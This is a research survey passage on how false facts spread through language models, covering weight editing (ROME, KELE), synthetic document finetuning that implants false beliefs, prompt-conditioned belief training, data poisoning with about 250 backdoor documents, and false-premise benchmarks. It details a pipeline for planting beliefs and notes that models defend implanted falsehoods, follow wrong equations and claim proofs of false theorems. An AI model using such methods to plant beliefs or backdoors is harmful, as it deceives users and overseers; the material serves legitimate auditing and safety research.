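ROME edits a fact by changing one matrix in one layer, so the edit works only when the subject's vector passes through that matrix. A question that names the Eiffel Tower provides this vector from the start, but a question like "In which city is the tower that houses the restaurant Le Jules Verne?" requires the model to identify the tower first. If it does so at layer 12 and the edit is in layer 5, the tower's vector doesn't pass through the edited matrix, and the model retrieves the city from later layers that still store Paris.

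He and colleagues tested this by making the same kinds of edit at different depths of GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They scored two-hop questions and also rewordings of the edited fact on its own:

| Edited layer | Edited fact comes first: reworded fact | Edited fact comes first: two-hop | Edited fact comes second: reworded fact | Edited fact comes second: two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
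| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

As the account predicts, early edits work better for the first hop and late edits for the second. The raw figures understate the benefit of a late edit, because late edits often fail even when the same fact is reworded. The subject's vector varies more with wording in later layers. The cosine similarity between the vectors from two wordings falls from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. Dividing each two-hop score by the score on the reworded fact roughly corrects for this. Between layers 5 and 20, the corrected score rises from 5% to 36% for edits to the second fact and falls from 31% to 10% for edits to the first.

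He et al. used a method they call redundant editing, writing the same fact into six layers so that at least one copy would come before the point where the model looks it up. Average two-hop accuracy rose by 15.5 points. The gain came entirely from edits to the second fact, where accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. For edits to the first fact, accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

This result is weaker support for the layer explanation than it seems, because the score can also rise when the model hasn't identified the subject. When the edited fact comes second, the edited object is itself the right answer, so a model that outputs "Rome" for any tower would get the question about Le Jules Verne right without identifying the tower. The six-copy edit made this kind of error common, since most similar subjects lost their old object. A fairer test would add a control question about a tower that the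 edit should not affect.

The RippleEdits results support the layer explanation less, since GPT-2 XL did about equally well after ROME edits whether the edited fact came first or second. But the similar scores don't rule out a layer effect, because the two kinds of question were filtered differently, and here too a model could answer correctly when the edited fact came second by repeating the edited object.

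### The edited answer can crowd out the conclusion

An edited model asked about the river at the Eiffel Tower may reply "Rome". He and colleagues measured how often this happens after edits to the first fact. They counted the two-hop questions that a model answered correctly, then removed the first hop's answer from the model's candidates and counted again. The overfit rate is the share of the second count that the first had missed:

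overfit rate = (correct after removal − correct before removal) / correct after removal

With layer 5 edited, GPT-J answered 85 questions correctly before the removal and 121 after it, an overfit rate of 29.8%, compared with 3.2% for the unedited model. With six copies of the edit, the rate reached 55.8%, which helps explain why redundant editing did not help when the edited fact came first.

In these cases, the model's second choice was the conclusion that follows from the false premise. It ranked "Tiber" just behind "Rome", so the premise had spread one hop further than the answer showed. An auditor who read only the top answer would miss this and record a failure to spread. Anything that made the model less inclined to repeat "Rome" could then lead it to answer "Tiber".

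### The old fact can survive and pull the answer back

ROME makes "Rome" more probable than "Paris", but it doesn't necessarily remove "Paris". In a study by He and colleagues, the original answer was still among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases after an edit. *KELE* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such remnants lead edited models to give the old answers to multi-hop questions.

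They measured the remnant with a Retain Score. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. The Retain Score is

RS = (*D*ₒ − μ) / σ

where *D*ₒ is the logit of the old object, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the logits. A score of 10 puts "Paris" ten standard deviations above the average token. Zhang and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME and grouped MQuAKE questions by Retain Score. As the score rose, the model gave the old answer more often and the new answer less often. They added up the scores for all the edits behind a question, so a high total may partly reflect a question with more edits, which could be harder. That might account for some of the drop in new answers, but it would not explain why old ones became more common.

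A better test is to remove the old fact and see what happens. KELE works like ROME, but when it searches for the new value it also penalizes the old object for staying among the model's top candidates. The scores below are averages over three ways of prompting, one of which asks for written reasoning:

| Model | Editing method | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | None | 7.7% | 48.4% |
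| LLaMA-2 7B | ROME | 14.0% | 37.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | KELE | 19.0% | 27.4% |
| GPT-J | None | 5.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 14.6% | 18.4% |
| GPT-J | KELE | 16.4% | 13.3% |

After a ROME edit, LLaMA-2 was still more than twice as likely to give the old answer as the new one. The unedited model gave the new answer 7.7% of the time, so the edit raised that rate by only about 6 percentage points.

Compared with ROME, KELE lowered LLaMA-2's rate of old answers by about 10 points but raised its rate of new answers by only 5. On GPT-J, the old answers fell by 5 points and the new ones rose by 2. What remains of the old fact therefore prevents some new answers, but removing it often leads to a different wrong answer. Stronger erasure in GPT-J kept reducing old answers without producing more new ones. After ROME, old answers made up only about 22% of GPT-J's failures and 43% of LLaMA-2's, so most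 failures in these tests need another explanation.

### An edit spreads to facts that depend on the same weights

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, leave aside the order of the hops and ask which weights two facts have in common. For a question *q* and its answer *a*, the gradient ∇P(*a*|*q*) lists how much the answer's probability would change with a small change to each weight. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of two facts *x* and *y*:

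GradSim(*x*, *y*) = cos(∇P(*a*ₓ|*q*ₓ), ∇P(*a*ᵧ|*q*ᵧ))

A GradSim value near 1 means that the same changes to the weights make both answers more probable, while a value near 0 means that a weight change that affects one has little effect on the other. We can expect GradSim to be related to spread because a small step of size η along the gradient of *x* changes the probability of *y*'s answer by about η times the dot product of the two gradients, which is their cosine multiplied by their lengths. ROME and MEMIT don't take such a small step, so experiments are needed to find out whether GradSim predicts their effects.

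Qin and colleagues applied both methods to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B and tested them on RippleEdits. GradSim correlated with success on questions whose answers should change, with a correlation as high as 0.85. They found no significant correlation on questions whose answers should stay the same. The results fell into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect whether an edit succeeded at all, and they do not claim that similar gradients cause the spread.

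GradSim is most useful for helping to explain errors. Qin and colleagues describe three, using an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen.

**Negation.** The edited model also completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated sentences are very similar, so an edit that makes "Syria" more likely in one also makes it more likely in the other. The paper's conclusion links all three errors to low GradSim, but GradSim is high for this one. It tracks whether an edit spreads to another sentence, even when the result is wrong.

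In one example of **over-ripple**, a model asked after the edit what language DiCaprio speaks answers "Syria" instead of "Arabic". On this question, the gradient for "Syria" is much more similar to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" is. GradSim, which measures this similarity, therefore offers an explanation of the error in terms of the model's weights. Answering "Rome" to a question about a river is the same kind of error.

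In Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, editing a fact in one language had little effect on answers in the other. Most GradSim values between the two versions of a fact were close to zero. For example, if an edit in English changed the Eiffel Tower's location, the model might still answer "Paris" when asked in Chinese.

### Training affects whether facts combine at all

All four explanations assume that the model can combine the facts without writing anything down. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, using small models trained from scratch. They invented biographies for 100,000 people, each with a friend and an enemy. Every person had ordinary biographies, but only one group also appeared in texts that joined two facts, such as a person's friend and that friend's birthday. They then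 trained the models to answer two-hop questions about some people from this group and tested them on the rest of the group and on people who had never appeared in a joined text.

Without the joined texts, a model could answer 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of two-hop questions. With the best mixture of texts, it answered 76% of two-hop test questions about people who had appeared in joined texts. For people who had never appeared in them, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% in all nine mixtures. Texts that left out the friend's name, as the test questions did, improved accuracy, while texts that spelled it out did not help on their own.

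Even the 76% may not show inference. The joined texts also covered the exposed people in the test, so the model could have memorized when a person's friend was born without using the friend's identity. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the training created associations about particular people, not a general method for combining facts. If so, editing who the friend is would not change the model's answer about when the friend was born.

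A great many texts mention the Eiffel Tower with the Seine, and hardly any mention it with the Tiber. If Karmim and colleagues' finding also holds for large models, a false fact about a famous subject should spread poorly, because the old conclusions have support that doesn't depend on the edited fact. That would fit the gap in RippleEdits between popular and random subjects. But Yao and colleagues' swap is evidence against that prediction. Few training texts can have given the renminbi as the currency of the Eiffel Tower's country, yet swaps of that kind usually worked, so the later layers of these larger models evidently can apply a fact about one entity in a new setting. Karmim and colleagues' models had at most 774 million parameters and learned only from artificial text, so their result may not carry over.

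Training can also teach a model to use a particular edited fact. Yao and colleagues' method, CaKE, trains the model on short tasks that require the new fact along with a made-up one. For example, they tell the model that Japan is green and ask for the capital of the green country. On MQuAKE, Llama 3 8B answered 57.3% of multi-hop questions correctly after CaKE and 17.6% after ROME, while the two methods were close on single facts (90.6% and 86.8%). Most of the difference therefore came from how well the model used the new fact, and the same training would help a false fact spread.

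### Which explanations can hold together

The explanations predict different answers to the questions about the tower:

| Explanation | Where the false fact should surface | What a failure should look like |
|---|---|---|
| The edit sits too early for the second hop | Questions that name the tower | "Paris" when another fact leads to the tower, as with Le Jules Verne |
| The edited answer crowds out the conclusion | Just below the top answer | "Rome" as the name of a river or a language |
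| The old fact survives | Subjects that the model knew less well | "The Seine", until someone erases Paris |
| Spread follows shared weights | Questions with similar gradients, including negated ones | No change when the question is in another language |
| The model stored the conclusion separately | Conclusions that it has to work out | "The Seine", even after someone erases Paris |

Crowding out produces the answer "Rome", while a surviving old fact produces "the Seine", so only one of them can explain any single answer. The same edit can still cause both failures across different answers. He et al. suggest that ROME adds a strong new signal on top of the old one. If the new signal is too strong, the model repeats the new fact, and if it is too weak, the old answer returns. A stronger edit would then reduce the second failure but increase the first.

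A surviving fact and a separately stored conclusion are harder to tell apart, because both lead the model to answer "the Seine". Erasing the old fact separates them. When KELE did this in LLaMA-2, it removed about a quarter of the old answers that remained after ROME, so the surviving fact was probably behind at least those. The rest could be stored conclusions or signs of incomplete erasure. The layer explanation doesn't cover stored conclusions, because no choice of layer will help if the model never looks up the tower's city.

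GradSim is compatible with all of these explanations because it describes the weights, not the order of the lookups. For instance, facts may have dissimilar gradients because they are stored in different layers. But GradSim is the same in both directions between two facts, while an inference may hold in only one. An edit that moves the tower to Rome implies that it is in Italy, but an edit that moves it to Italy doesn't imply that it is in Rome. Running both edits on the same model would show whether their effects spread in the direction of the inference or depend only on the overlap in weights.

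## False facts learned from many training documents

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model further on thousands of generated texts that all treat a chosen claim as true. In most tests so far, false premises learned this way spread much further than those inserted by weight editing, as long as they are fairly plausible.

Slocum and colleagues study the method because control over what a model treats as true could help safety researchers. For example, researchers could build models with known hidden flaws to test auditing methods.

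### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The procedure has four steps:

1. **Describe a world in which the claim is true.** One of the claims is that financial traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. Its description has an invented economist who discovered this in 2018, a brain-scan study, an analysis of 14 million trades and a hedge fund that improved its predictions by 23%.
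2. **Generate varied documents.** A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then thinks of ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. The result is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at a cost of roughly $80 per claim.
3. **Mix in ordinary web text.** The researchers add 40,000 web pages and put a short tag at the top of each generated document. Without these measures, the model brings up the claim in unrelated answers. One model, trained on false claims about a drug for the disease ALS, mentioned the drug when someone asked about careers in health policy.
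4. **Finetune.** The model learns to predict the next token of each text, as it did in its original training. The tag itself doesn't count towards the training score, so the model learns to write about the claim after the tag without learning to produce the tag.

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 claims and grouped them by how strongly a model's existing knowledge contradicts them. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its original training data ends.

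| Plausibility class | Claims | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days and never applied it | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment in 2022 that removed abortion protections | Reports of the event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
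| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |

Results for events after the cutoff are the least informative, because the untrained model already rated many of these claims as likely. The published list of these claims also includes a real event, the attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025.

### How far the claims spread

Slocum and colleagues use the term *belief depth* for how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. It depends on whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally like a true statement.

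The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on one claim at a time and compared the results with prompting and weight editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, a method based on MEMIT that limits each change to avoid altering other facts. They split each description into single-sentence claims and edited those into the model.

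Three tests measured how far a claim spread. For the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F), they were:

- **Downstream tasks**, such as writing the code for a smart oven.
- **Causal implications**, such as the safety rules that a commercial bakery needs. The question doesn't mention the baking temperature.
- **Fermi estimates**, which are rough calculations from assumed quantities, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. A hotter oven wears out sooner, and an oven that wears out sooner costs more to maintain, so the budget is several hops from the claim.

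A second model judged whether each response matched the false description or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. Both prompting and document training made responses reflect the claims in all three kinds of test, though less reliably for egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed, and adding more rewordings of each edit didn't help. Training on English documents affected answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as much as those in English.

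The claim about Fibonacci prices shows what such an answer looks like in full. The researchers asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine behavioural psychology with quantitative finance. The models made these assumptions:

| Method | Programmes | Students in each | Yearly tuition | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document training | 14 | 68 | $64,350 | $66.0 million |
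| Prompting | 23 | 20 | $50,000 | $23.0 million |
| AlphaEdit | 17 | 25 | $55,000 | $23.4 million |

The document-trained model multiplied its figures to get about $61 million, took off 13% for students who drop out and added $12.7 million for research partnerships. It used the false claim to explain the demand for these programmes, writing that trading firms had begun to use the Fibonacci pattern and needed people who understood both psychology and mathematics.

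These answers don't show that the false premise caused the extra $43 million. The prompted model cited the same premise and got almost the same total as the edited model, which didn't mention it. Most of the gap comes from the figure of 68 students, which the document-trained model gave without a reason. Each model also answered only once, so attributing the gap to the premise would require a paired test with many repetitions.

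### Did the model infer the consequence or remember it?

The training documents can state a consequence of the false claim outright, because they are generated from a description that includes some of the claim's implications, and the generating model may add others. A correct answer about a consequence could therefore be recalled from a document rather than inferred from the claim.

The judging rules in Slocum and colleagues' study do little to separate the two. A Fermi estimate counts as fitting the false world only if the response contains specific details of that world, such as its quantities, methods or institutions. A number that only moves in the expected direction doesn't count. This rule guards against coincidences, but it also favours answers that repeat the documents. Asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the document-trained model said yes and cited the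 invented economist, the brain scans, the 14 million trades and the 23% improvement, all of which were in the original description.

The tests show that the model brings the claim into tasks that look nothing like its training documents, but they don't show how many steps it can infer on its own. A cleaner test would remove one chosen consequence of the claim from every document and then ask the model about it.

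*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis, and found much less spread. Training shifted the sentiment of answers to directly related questions, but did not change answers to loosely related ones or the models' behaviour in downstream tasks. These topics call for a value judgment as well as facts, so a model could absorb the facts and still give the same advice. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that every claim will spread widely if a model sees enough documents about it.

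### Why documents spread a claim better than an edit

Variety among the documents seems to matter most. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but the claim spread much more to indirect questions when the documents were varied. A model trained on paraphrases can evidently learn to repeat a claim without learning where else it applies.

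This fits the finding by Karmim and colleagues that small models could combine two facts about a person only if that person had appeared in texts that joined such facts. Varied documents about hot ovens put the false temperature next to recipes, burns and repair bills, so training on them can change what the model recalls about each subject. An edit to the cake's temperature supplies no such text. Connecting the two studies is only a plausible inference, since neither tested it in the other's setting.

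The comparison with AlphaEdit is also uneven. AlphaEdit needs a short subject and object, while the claims are stories with many parts. An edit such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is too short to connect with the rest of the story, but a longer version blurs the internal vector that the edit uses as its key. Documents may therefore work better partly because they tell a coherent story.

The documents didn't have to look trustworthy. Replacing real institutions with invented ones, or removing them, made no difference. Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others, although the model could recognize the documents as false when asked. Labeling false documents may therefore do little to protect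 a model that is trained on them.

One measure did prevent the model from adopting the false claims. The researchers trained it on conversations whose instructions called the claims false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instructions, the model went back to the true facts.

### Plausible claims hold up under challenge

In August 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment on abortion. Slocum and colleagues gave models the false claim that it had passed, using prompts, model editing or training on documents. They then told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense. The prompted and edited models gave the true result, but the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

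The model also defended the claim throughout a four-turn debate with another model. When its opponent argued that such a narrow win was unlikely to have immediate legal effects, the model replied with details from the false description, such as high turnout in rural counties. The supporting details that help a claim spread can also help a model defend it against objections.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, on six of the claims and tried four ways of making it reason longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently weakened the model's belief in the claims. It reversed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases, and when it did so on the more plausible claims, it usually switched from the truth to the falsehood. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not reward a model for questioning what it has learned.

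Contradicting evidence worked better. When a simulated web search returned the true account, the model's support for the false claim fell substantially. But a search that returned the false account had a similarly strong effect on the untrained model. The improvement seems to come from a general tendency to follow search results, so it doesn't show that the model had recovered the truth.

Egregious claims were much more brittle. Models often dropped them when told to look for errors in a text, or when shown the true and false descriptions side by side. The best predictor of success was the probability that the model gave to the false answer before training, which explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Egregious claims are probably more brittle because they conflict with many facts that the documents never mention. For instance, an inverse cube law for gravity contradicts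 what the model has learned about orbits, and a request to find errors can bring that knowledge up. A false claim that a golfer turned down a contract conflicts with few other facts.

Slocum and colleagues found a similar divide inside the models. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter set, whose training included other implanted claims, missed eight of the false implanted claims, including all five about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims the probes caught, because the generated documents use words of surprise more often than ordinary text does, and the probes may have detected traces of that.

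### One model for any false fact

Synthetic document finetuning normally needs a new training run for each claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They generated documents about many false facts and, before each document, added a tag containing its fact. The model learned to follow a tagged fact with text in which that fact is true. They call this method prompt-conditioned synthetic document finetuning.

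They then tested the model on facts that had no training documents, so it couldn't have memorized the consequences from such documents. Given a tag stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the model calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023. Other test questions needed less inference. For one, the model had to write a trivia question about the film stock used for *The Godfather*, and the tag already named the stock.

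Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that rely on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate of Qwen3-8B was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Each tenfold increase between 100 and 10,000 facts added about 0.1. These test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On claims from two public datasets, including RippleEdits, the rate was about 0.6 after training on 4,000 facts, compared with 0.76 on the researchers' own test facts.

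The belief rate is stricter than adoption because it counts only answers that use the false fact without citing the prompt. An answer that begins "according to the provided facts" and then relies on the false fact has adopted it, but doesn't count toward the belief rate. In one experiment, the original model used the false fact in 30% of its answers, but in only 8% did it do so without citing the prompt. A larger, 27-billion-parameter model used the tagged facts about 90% of the time after training, but its rate without citations never rose above 20%. Some of the rise in the belief rate from 0.09 to 0.86 may therefore reflect a change in how the model presents a fact it would have used anyway.

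Sutradhar and Roger next used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it acted on the fact without naming the tag as the source. This raised the belief rate further, in some tests to the level of a model trained on documents about that one fact. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, and the researchers warn that the model might have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before.

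They therefore added the falsity readout, a check that played no part in the reward. It uses a Jacobian lens, which translates the vectors in the model's middle layers into the words they make more likely. The readout is the average number of words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese, among the top ten. At the end of the tag, the original model scored 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The prompt-conditioned model, before reinforcement learning, scored 0.013 and 0.010, so the readout showed almost no sign that this model represented the false facts as false.

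That evidence has two weaknesses. First, training also lowered the readout for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so the model may have become less likely to register falsehoods in general. Second, the readout did not predict which facts the prompt-conditioned model would keep when a user challenged it, although it predicted this moderately well after reinforcement learning (correlation −0.37). The original model kept to a false fact after two challenges in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the prompt-conditioned model and 55% after reinforcement learning.

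Training on false documents can also make a model less accurate about things unrelated to the false claim, and a test of only the claim's consequences would miss this. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%, compared with 34.3% for models trained on documents about a single false fact and 11.6% for the prompt-conditioned model.

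### How few false documents are enough

These experiments used far more text about a claim than most errors would get in ordinary training data. When Slocum and colleagues tried smaller sets, models usually began to learn claims at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using all different ones, but the result for one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50% when they repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones.

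True statements in the same training data can weaken the effect of a false one. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 well-established facts. They varied the share of statements that gave a plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

| Share of false statements in training | False answers afterwards |
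|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55% |

When every statement was false, the models' preferences began to shift after about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens per fact. That is far less than in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, but the two thresholds aren't directly comparable because Churina and colleagues looked for the first visible shift, used smaller models, and trained them only on these statements. The percentages cover only questions about the facts themselves, so they measure how often a model took up a false fact, not how far the fact spread.

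An attacker may need very few documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Clean text rarely contradicts a backdoor, because it hardly ever contains the trigger. But it often contradicts a false fact about a famous subject, so 250 documents may be far too few to teach a model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

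## False premises supplied in the question

A user's question can introduce a false premise into the prompt. For example, "Which phrasebook should I take to the Eiffel Tower in Rome?" assumes that the tower is in Rome, which conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge (the information stored in its weights) that the tower is in Paris.

If a user asks which phrasebook to pack for a trip to the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model has three options. It can treat the premise as a hypothesis and work out what would follow if it were true, treat it as an instruction and recommend an Italian phrasebook because the user seems to want one, or correct it and recommend a French phrasebook. A novelist whose story puts the tower in Rome needs the Italian phrasebook and a tourist needs the correction, but both might type the same question.

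### Question sets that reward opposite answers

In a counterfactual question set, the prompt openly states a false premise and the model has to reason from it, as when in-context editing uses "Imagine that". If the prompt says to imagine the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should recommend an Italian phrasebook for visitors, not a French one. In a false-presupposition set, an ordinary question takes the false premise for granted, and the model should point out the mistake. The *MultiHoax* guidelines for checkers describe such a premise as one that makes the question impossible to answer correctly.

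*BrokenMath* (2025) applies the idea to mathematics by asking models to prove false theorems. GPT-5 mini created the theorems by altering competition problems. An expert then reworded them to sound as plausible as possible and discarded any that were too obviously false. According to the announcement of INSAIT's *BrokenMath*, there are 504 theorems in total, and even GPT-5 wrote proofs of false statements. *RPCBench* (2026), a set of flawed requests for recommendations, gives separate scores for noticing a flaw and finding its cause, since a model can object to a question for the wrong reason.

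### Wrong equations in problems that models could solve

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, studied how a user's wrong equations affect mathematical reasoning. They took 400 questions from four standard datasets and had GPT-4 write equations that would help solve them. GPT-4o-mini then introduced errors of the kind people make, such as a changed number, a wrong operation or two swapped values. The prompt presented the altered equations as "the equations that can be used to solve the problem".

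The researchers scored each model only on questions it had answered correctly without the wrong equations, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the losses. The scores without wrong equations are below 100% because a model's answers vary from run to run. The last column shows the results when the prompt also told the model to point out and correct any errors.

| Model | No wrong equations | Wrong equations | Wrong equations, told to correct |
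|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 85.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 95.2% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 96.4% | 56.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.4% | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.7% | 40.7% | 26.8% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.9% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

To see how the errors spread, the researchers classified 400 responses from the eight models they tested. Without the instruction, the models challenged the wrong equations in 14.5% of responses and replaced them with the right ones in only 9.75%. They followed the wrong equations in 41.75% of responses, and 63% of those ended in a wrong answer. At least 43.75% of responses neither challenged nor followed the equations. In these cases a model can still reach the right answer by solving the problem itself, but it doesn't tell the user about the mistake.

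The setup probably encouraged models to follow the equations. In the default condition, the prompt included a worked example in which the equations were correct and relying on them was right.

The instruction to correct errors changed what the models wrote more than it improved their answers. With the instruction, they attempted a correction in 83% of responses but got the equations right in only 48.25%. Three of the eight models became less accurate. The smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, attempted a correction in 51.5% of responses, up from 2.25%, but nearly all of its corrections were wrong.

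### Early corrections work best

Feng and colleagues next wrote part of the answer themselves and let three of the smaller Llama models continue from there. When the first step replaced the wrong equations with the right ones, Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy rose from 38% to about 77%, compared with 88% when it had never seen the wrong equations. Corrections worked best in the first tenth of the steps. Later ones helped less, probably because errors had already built up, and for the 1B model even a right correction could then leave accuracy lower than no correction at all. The researchers supplied the right equations, so these results don't measure how often a model would find them by itself.

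They then trained GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples in which the first step corrects the user's equations. Its accuracy with wrong equations rose from 85.6% to 95.1%, and to 95.7% when the prompt also included an instruction to correct them. With both the training and the instruction, about 80% of its corrections were right. But every training example contained wrong equations, so the model may have learned to dispute any equations it receives, which could be checked by testing it with correct ones.

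A model that objects to false premises more often can also object to sound questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) measured this with Llama-3.1-8B on 240 questions from CREPE, a false-presupposition dataset. Half had a false premise and half were sound. When the prompt told the model to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. In one case, it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. An automatic check confirmed a correct objection for only 47% of the false premises. When a trained classifier chose which questions to challenge, the model objected to 14% of the sound questions but caught only 42% of the false premises.

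### Newer models and longer reasoning

The models in the equations study date from 2024, when few models reasoned at length before answering. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, compared six newer models with reasoning turned on and off, or set to different levels. They used about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. For each claim, they wrote prompts that presupposed it to five different degrees, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim with citations.

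Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. Some models improved partly because they disagreed more often in general. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 8B gained 12.5 points on false claims and lost 7 on true ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both.

The researchers also read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed some doubt in its reasoning. In most of those, it then made small errors while gathering evidence and built on those errors in later steps. A false premise in the question can therefore lead a model to invent more false premises to support it.

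Longer reasoning can also make models worse at handling false premises. In *PVFH-Bench* (2026), which uses questions about images, five models' average accuracy on one type of false-premise question fell from 60.9% to 40.2% when reasoning was turned on. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports results for BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Models clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions across 88 combinations of model and setting, and more reasoning didn't reliably raise that rate. Nonsense questions are a special case, though, because a false premise usually makes sense but is untrue.

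News questions are harder because the model may need to look up the facts. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested chatbots with web search in February 2026. On ordinary multiple-choice questions about the day's news, four of them scored between 88% and 96%. The researchers then changed one detail in each question. For example, one question credited a figure to the wrong organization. Accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, compares how often the chatbots flagged the false detail with how often they chose the right answer:

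| Chatbot | Flagged the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Claude noticed most of the false details but sometimes chose an answer that accepted them anyway. The multiple-choice format may explain some of these errors, because the right choice was "Insufficient information to answer" and a chatbot got no credit for explaining the mistake if it then picked the closest of the other options. In an open conversation, the user would at least have learned of the mistake from the explanation.

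The most recent results come from mathematics, where the best models have improved quickly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a regularly updated test that asks models to try to prove false claims drawn from new research papers. A response gets no marks if it claims a proof and full marks if it says the statement is false. A model that always admitted it couldn't find a proof would score 66.7%. In the October 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 77.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 39.8%. Because Gemini scored below 66.7%, it must have claimed some false proofs or changed some statements into ones it could prove without saying so.

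When the test began in March, models regularly claimed to have proved false statements. In the August edition, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses did. Of these, 77 identified the statement as false, and the other 91 reported that the model couldn't prove it. Those 91 responses also stopped the false premise from spreading, even though they didn't identify it as false.

### TRACK: when true updates don't spread

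The opposite problem arises when the model is wrong and the prompt is right. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this called TRACK (Testing Reasoning Amid Conflicting Knowledge). The paper's lead author, Yiyang Feng, also co-led the equations study.

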